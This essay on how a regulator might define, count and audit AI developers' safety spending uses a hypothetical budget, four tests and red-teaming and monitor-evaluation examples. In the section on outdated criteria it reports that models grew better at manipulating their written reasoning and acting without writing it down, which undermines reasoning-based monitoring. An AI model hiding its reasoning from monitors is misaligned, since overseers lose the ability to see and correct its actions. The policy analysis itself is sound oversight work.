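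The paper describes a third of the budget as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, and doesn't derive the figure from an estimate of what safety work would cost. But if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to work that is neither safety nor capabilities. The proposal therefore needs at least three categories and a rule for sorting work into them.

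A compulsory minimum for safety research would need the same rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to set a minimum share of computing power for "transparent safety research". Gan notes that outsiders can detect and count computing power fairly well but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research.

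### One budget, two safety shares

The table uses a hypothetical company with a $1bn research budget to show how much the amount counted as safety spending depends on the definition. The narrow definition follows OpenAI's pledge and counts only work on controlling future systems. The broad definition counts anything the company could plausibly describe as preventing harm.

| Activity | Spending | Narrow | Broad |
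|---|---|---|---|
| General model research and training | $600m | No | No |
| Training on human feedback | $150m | No | Yes |
| Monitoring AI agents during training | $80m | No | Yes |
| Cyber-defence tools | $60m | No | Yes |
| Content filters | $30m | No | Yes |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | $30m | No | Yes |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | $30m | Yes | Yes |
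| Methods for supervising systems smarter than people | $20m | Yes | Yes |
| **Safety share** | | **5%** | **40%** |

The company easily meets the one-third target under the broad definition but falls far short under the narrow one, and an auditor could confirm both percentages exactly.

Human feedback is the largest disputed item. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress", and gives training on human feedback as an example. An honest accountant at the company would have no obvious way to divide the $150m between safety and general AI work.

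OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the inference (running of models) it monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* shortened this to "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring". A reader who remembered the 2023 pledge could easily think that OpenAI was now keeping it, although the two percentages measure different things.

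Monitoring costs also rise with the risk a company takes. At a monitoring overhead of 20%, a developer that uses 100,000 chips to run powerful agents needs another 20,000 to monitor them. If it doubles the number of agents, it needs 40,000 chips for monitoring. Under the broad definition, its safety spending has doubled, but only because it is now running twice as many potentially dangerous systems.

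The share also depends on the total it is measured against. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If the invented company did the same and divided its spending in the same proportions, its narrow share would be 5% of research spending but only 2.5% of spending on both.

### What existing classifications are for

Researchers have already sorted AI safety work in several ways, mostly to help people find and compare it. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) groups 831 measures from 13 existing frameworks into the AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which is meant to provide a common frame of reference. It found that people use terms such as "red teaming" for quite different activities. The OECD hosts another mapping of AI safety measures, GRASP. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius,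 Slattery et al., 2025) classifies more than 950 laws, policies and similar documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover, which helps policymakers see what existing rules leave out.

These catalogues would give a regulator a good first list of eligible activities. But they describe measures without setting a minimum standard, and a company could match nearly everything it does to one of 831 entries.

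Outsiders have also tried to estimate from companies' publications how much of their research is about safety. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, Finke collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen markedly at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations.

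Readers soon found problems with both the numerator and the denominator. The count had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. And developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so the total leaves out much of their capability work. One commenter concluded that only private data could answer the question. Finke accepted some of the criticism and planned a second version. Requiring developers to report their work in fixed categories would supply the missing data.

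### Four tests for a safety activity

A regulator could adapt the EU's tests to AI in many ways. As an illustration, suppose that an activity counts as safety work only if it passes these four:

1. Named risk: the company states which risk the activity reduces, in which systems and for whom, choosing from an official list.
2. Evidence: a comparison that outsiders can repeat shows that the risk fell because of the activity.
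3. No serious increase in another risk: the activity does not make a different risk on the list much worse, including by making models more capable of causing harm.
4. Minimum conduct: the company publishes a safety framework, follows it, reports serious incidents and does not punish employees who raise concerns.

In the EU's terms, the invented company might then report that 40% of its budget was eligible and 12% aligned.

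People who disagree about which risks matter most would also disagree about the official list. If the list included both biased decisions and extinction, each side could read the part of a company's report that covers the risks it cares about, which would be more useful than a single total.

A before-and-after comparison on the same model would work best for the evidence test, and companies should not be the only ones to run it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such groups could supply evidence that a company's own staff might be reluctant to produce.

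### How four activities fare

The tests give clear answers for some activities, but often only after the regulator has split the activity into smaller parts. This table shows how the first three would probably apply:

| Activity | Named risk | Evidence | Other risks | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Clear | Easy to measure | Blocks some harmless requests | Passes, within a set limit |
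| Red-teaming followed by repairs | Clear | Repeat the attacks | Usually small | Passes |
| Red-teaming alone | Clear | No reduction yet | Usually small | Fails as written |
| Interpretability used in a monitor | Clear | Compare with and without it | Usually small | Passes if the monitor improves |
| Basic interpretability research | Clear but distant | None yet | May help capability research | No clear answer |
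| Giving defenders an existing cyber model | Clear | Count the flaws they fix | Depends on who gets access | Passes with tight controls |
| Training a stronger cyber model | Clear | Depends on what attackers would have done | Also useful to attackers | Probably fails |

Content filters, which block harmful requests or answers, are the easiest to judge because a tester can send the same requests to a model with and without its filter. Suppose the filter stops 95% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable if the filter stops instructions for biological weapons, but it would be much harder to defend for a filter on medical questions, where a wrongly blocked user might go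 without urgent advice. A regulator would therefore have to set a different limit for each risk.

Red-teaming makes a model safer only when someone repairs the faults it reveals. Suppose 60 of 200 attacks succeed, the company makes repairs, and a new team with the same time and resources succeeds with 12 of 200. The success rate has fallen from 30% to 6%, so the red-teaming and repairs together pass the evidence test. But a skilled team might attack a well-built model for weeks and find nothing. That work would be valuable because it gives the company some reason for confidence, but it would fail the test because it didn't reduce any risk.

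The regulator could relax the rule to cover tests whose results might change a release decision. Almost any test could meet that wording, so the company should have to state before running the test which result would delay the release.

Interpretability is harder still. Bengio and colleagues list it among the areas that need breakthroughs, so for much of the work, researchers can't yet show that it has reduced any risk. Some related methods are already in use. OpenAI's monitoring system, for example, starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough checks. To test the detectors, an assessor could plant misbehaviour in a set of runs and see whether the system catches more of it with them switched on.

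For basic research, a regulator could borrow the EU's allowance for capital spending on plans that may not work out. It could give research a provisional status, report it separately and require the researchers to publish their results, including failures. This would be more honest than pretending to know the benefit. But it would leave much of the most ambitious safety research outside the aligned total, and companies seeking a high aligned share might move money from it to filters.

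Cyber defence is the hardest activity to classify. OpenAI's *Safety* news page includes the November 2026 launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, under the label "Product". Cyberattacks are a real risk and the model may well reduce it, but a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes a council that will advise the company on "the boundary between useful, responsible capability and potential misuse", which nobody has settled.

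Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. He may be right, but if a regulator accepted this argument in a taxonomy, a company could report the training of its next flagship model as safety spending. To check the benefit, an auditor would also have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without the model, much as a carbon auditor has to guess what would have happened to a forest without the offset project. The regulator could avoid most of these problems by counting only steps taken after training, such as giving vetted defenders early access and repairing the flaws they find.

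The conduct test applies to the whole company, so a company that fails it has an aligned share of zero. The regulator would therefore have to choose the conditions with care. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses, while xAI and Mistral also sought defence partnerships. Its reviewers regard this as an emerging risk. If the conduct test excluded military work, all six companies would have an aligned share of zero, and readers could no longer use the figure to compare them. Conditions that an inspector can check and a careful company can meet, such as reporting incidents on time, would be more useful.

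### Objections and replies

The EU taxonomy mostly labelled companies that were already green, and a safety taxonomy might similarly reward developers for work they would have done anyway. Even so, it could make their claims more accurate, which is the main aim. Knowing what kind of work a company does may also help a regulator choose better rules.

Gan's model offers some support for this. In the model, a developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator must set the shares before knowing how safety research works. Gan measures how much this ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe. In one version, the increase is 5.9 percentage points in the worst case. Learning whether safety research also speeds up capabilities would reduce that to zero, while learning whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. The model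 assumes the regulator can get perfect information for free, which no real taxonomy could provide. But the result suggests that the rule against increasing other risks may be more useful than the label itself.

Large developers would strongly influence the criteria, because they employ many of the experts and hold most of the data. They could favour tests that match their existing work, or ones that smaller rivals can't afford. Bengio and colleagues disclose that one of them joined Google DeepMind after they had written the paper, which suggests how hard it would be to keep an expert panel independent. Exempting small developers would deal with the cost. Reporting disputed activities separately, as the EU requires for gas and nuclear power, would reduce large developers' influence.

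Criteria could also go out of date within months. Many developers monitor AI agents by reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. OpenAI designed its first public reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024 with this monitoring in mind. By September 2026, Pachocki was reporting that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing any of it down. A 2024 criterion requiring companies to read this reasoning would have been sensible then, but it would now certify a weaker check.

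Setting criteria for results instead of methods would help. A regulator could require a monitor to catch a given share of planted misbehaviour, whatever method it uses, and let each criterion expire after a year unless experts renewed it. The planted cases would need regular replacement, since developers would learn to catch the old ones. However, frequent revision gives companies a new chance to weaken the criteria every year.

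A more basic objection is that a taxonomy covers what companies do, not whether it makes the world safer. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, their allocation of computing power fell by 59.2% in a week, according to The Next Web. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. By these figures, Astra had used about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads studied, and the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI could truthfully report a severe restriction even though its research as a whole had barely slowed. The restriction may still have reduced risk, since its purpose was to move Astra into more secure environments and the other models were presumably less dangerous.

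Spending totals also don't show when the spending happened. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Devoting a constant share of about 15% of computing power to safety lowers that chance to 58%. A plan that costs customers the same but starts with more than a third of computing power in safety and cuts back later lowers it to 51%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but safety knowledge is plausibly worth more when it arrives early. A company should therefore report its safety spending every quarter instead of as one figure for several years.

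Finally, a company can do excellent safety research and ignore it. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The conduct test partly addresses this, but setting a careless company's share to zero also removes its reward for doing any safety work, and the public benefits from a good filter whoever builds it. It would be better to let the activity keep its status but bar the company from advertising its share until it meets the conduct rules.

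### Narrower designs

A regulator could adopt part of this system without the rest:

| Design | What the regulator defines | What outsiders could check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected words | Conditions for a few phrases, such as "independently tested" | Whether a company met the conditions | Similar phrases, and how much the company spends |
| Spending categories | Standard headings and counting rules | How much goes to each kind of work | Whether the work succeeds |
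| Full taxonomy | Headings, counting rules and pass marks | Which activities qualify | Basic research and activities that also help attackers |

Protected words are the cheapest option and would suit claims about products. They would do little to police claims about resources, because a company could avoid the word "safety" in its advertising and still give legislators a flattering figure for the share of its resources spent on safety.

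With spending categories, each large developer would report its computing power and staff time under the same headings, with separate lines for human feedback, monitoring and cyber defence. Nobody would have to decide officially whether these count as safety. A reader with a narrow definition of safety could calculate 5% from the invented company's figures, a reader with a broader one could calculate 40%, and both could see which headings explain the difference. This would reduce disagreement about scope, although companies might still measure the same work differently. An auditor would also need rules for projects that fit two headings, such as requiring the company to put the whole project under the less flattering one.

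OpenAI's pledge would have been far easier to check in this form. Under the more generous reading of the pledge, the company could have promised 20,600 H100 chips, or about 45 million chip-hours every quarter, for named categories of work until July 2027. Leike's team would have known by the end of the first quarter whether it was getting the promised compute.

Spending categories seem the best of the three designs to start with. They require the fewest judgements about what makes AI safe, and they would provide the data that a fuller taxonomy needs. The regulator could then add pass marks where measurement is already good enough, starting with content filters and red-teaming that leads to repairs. Interpretability could remain a separate category without a pass mark until researchers can better measure what it contributes.
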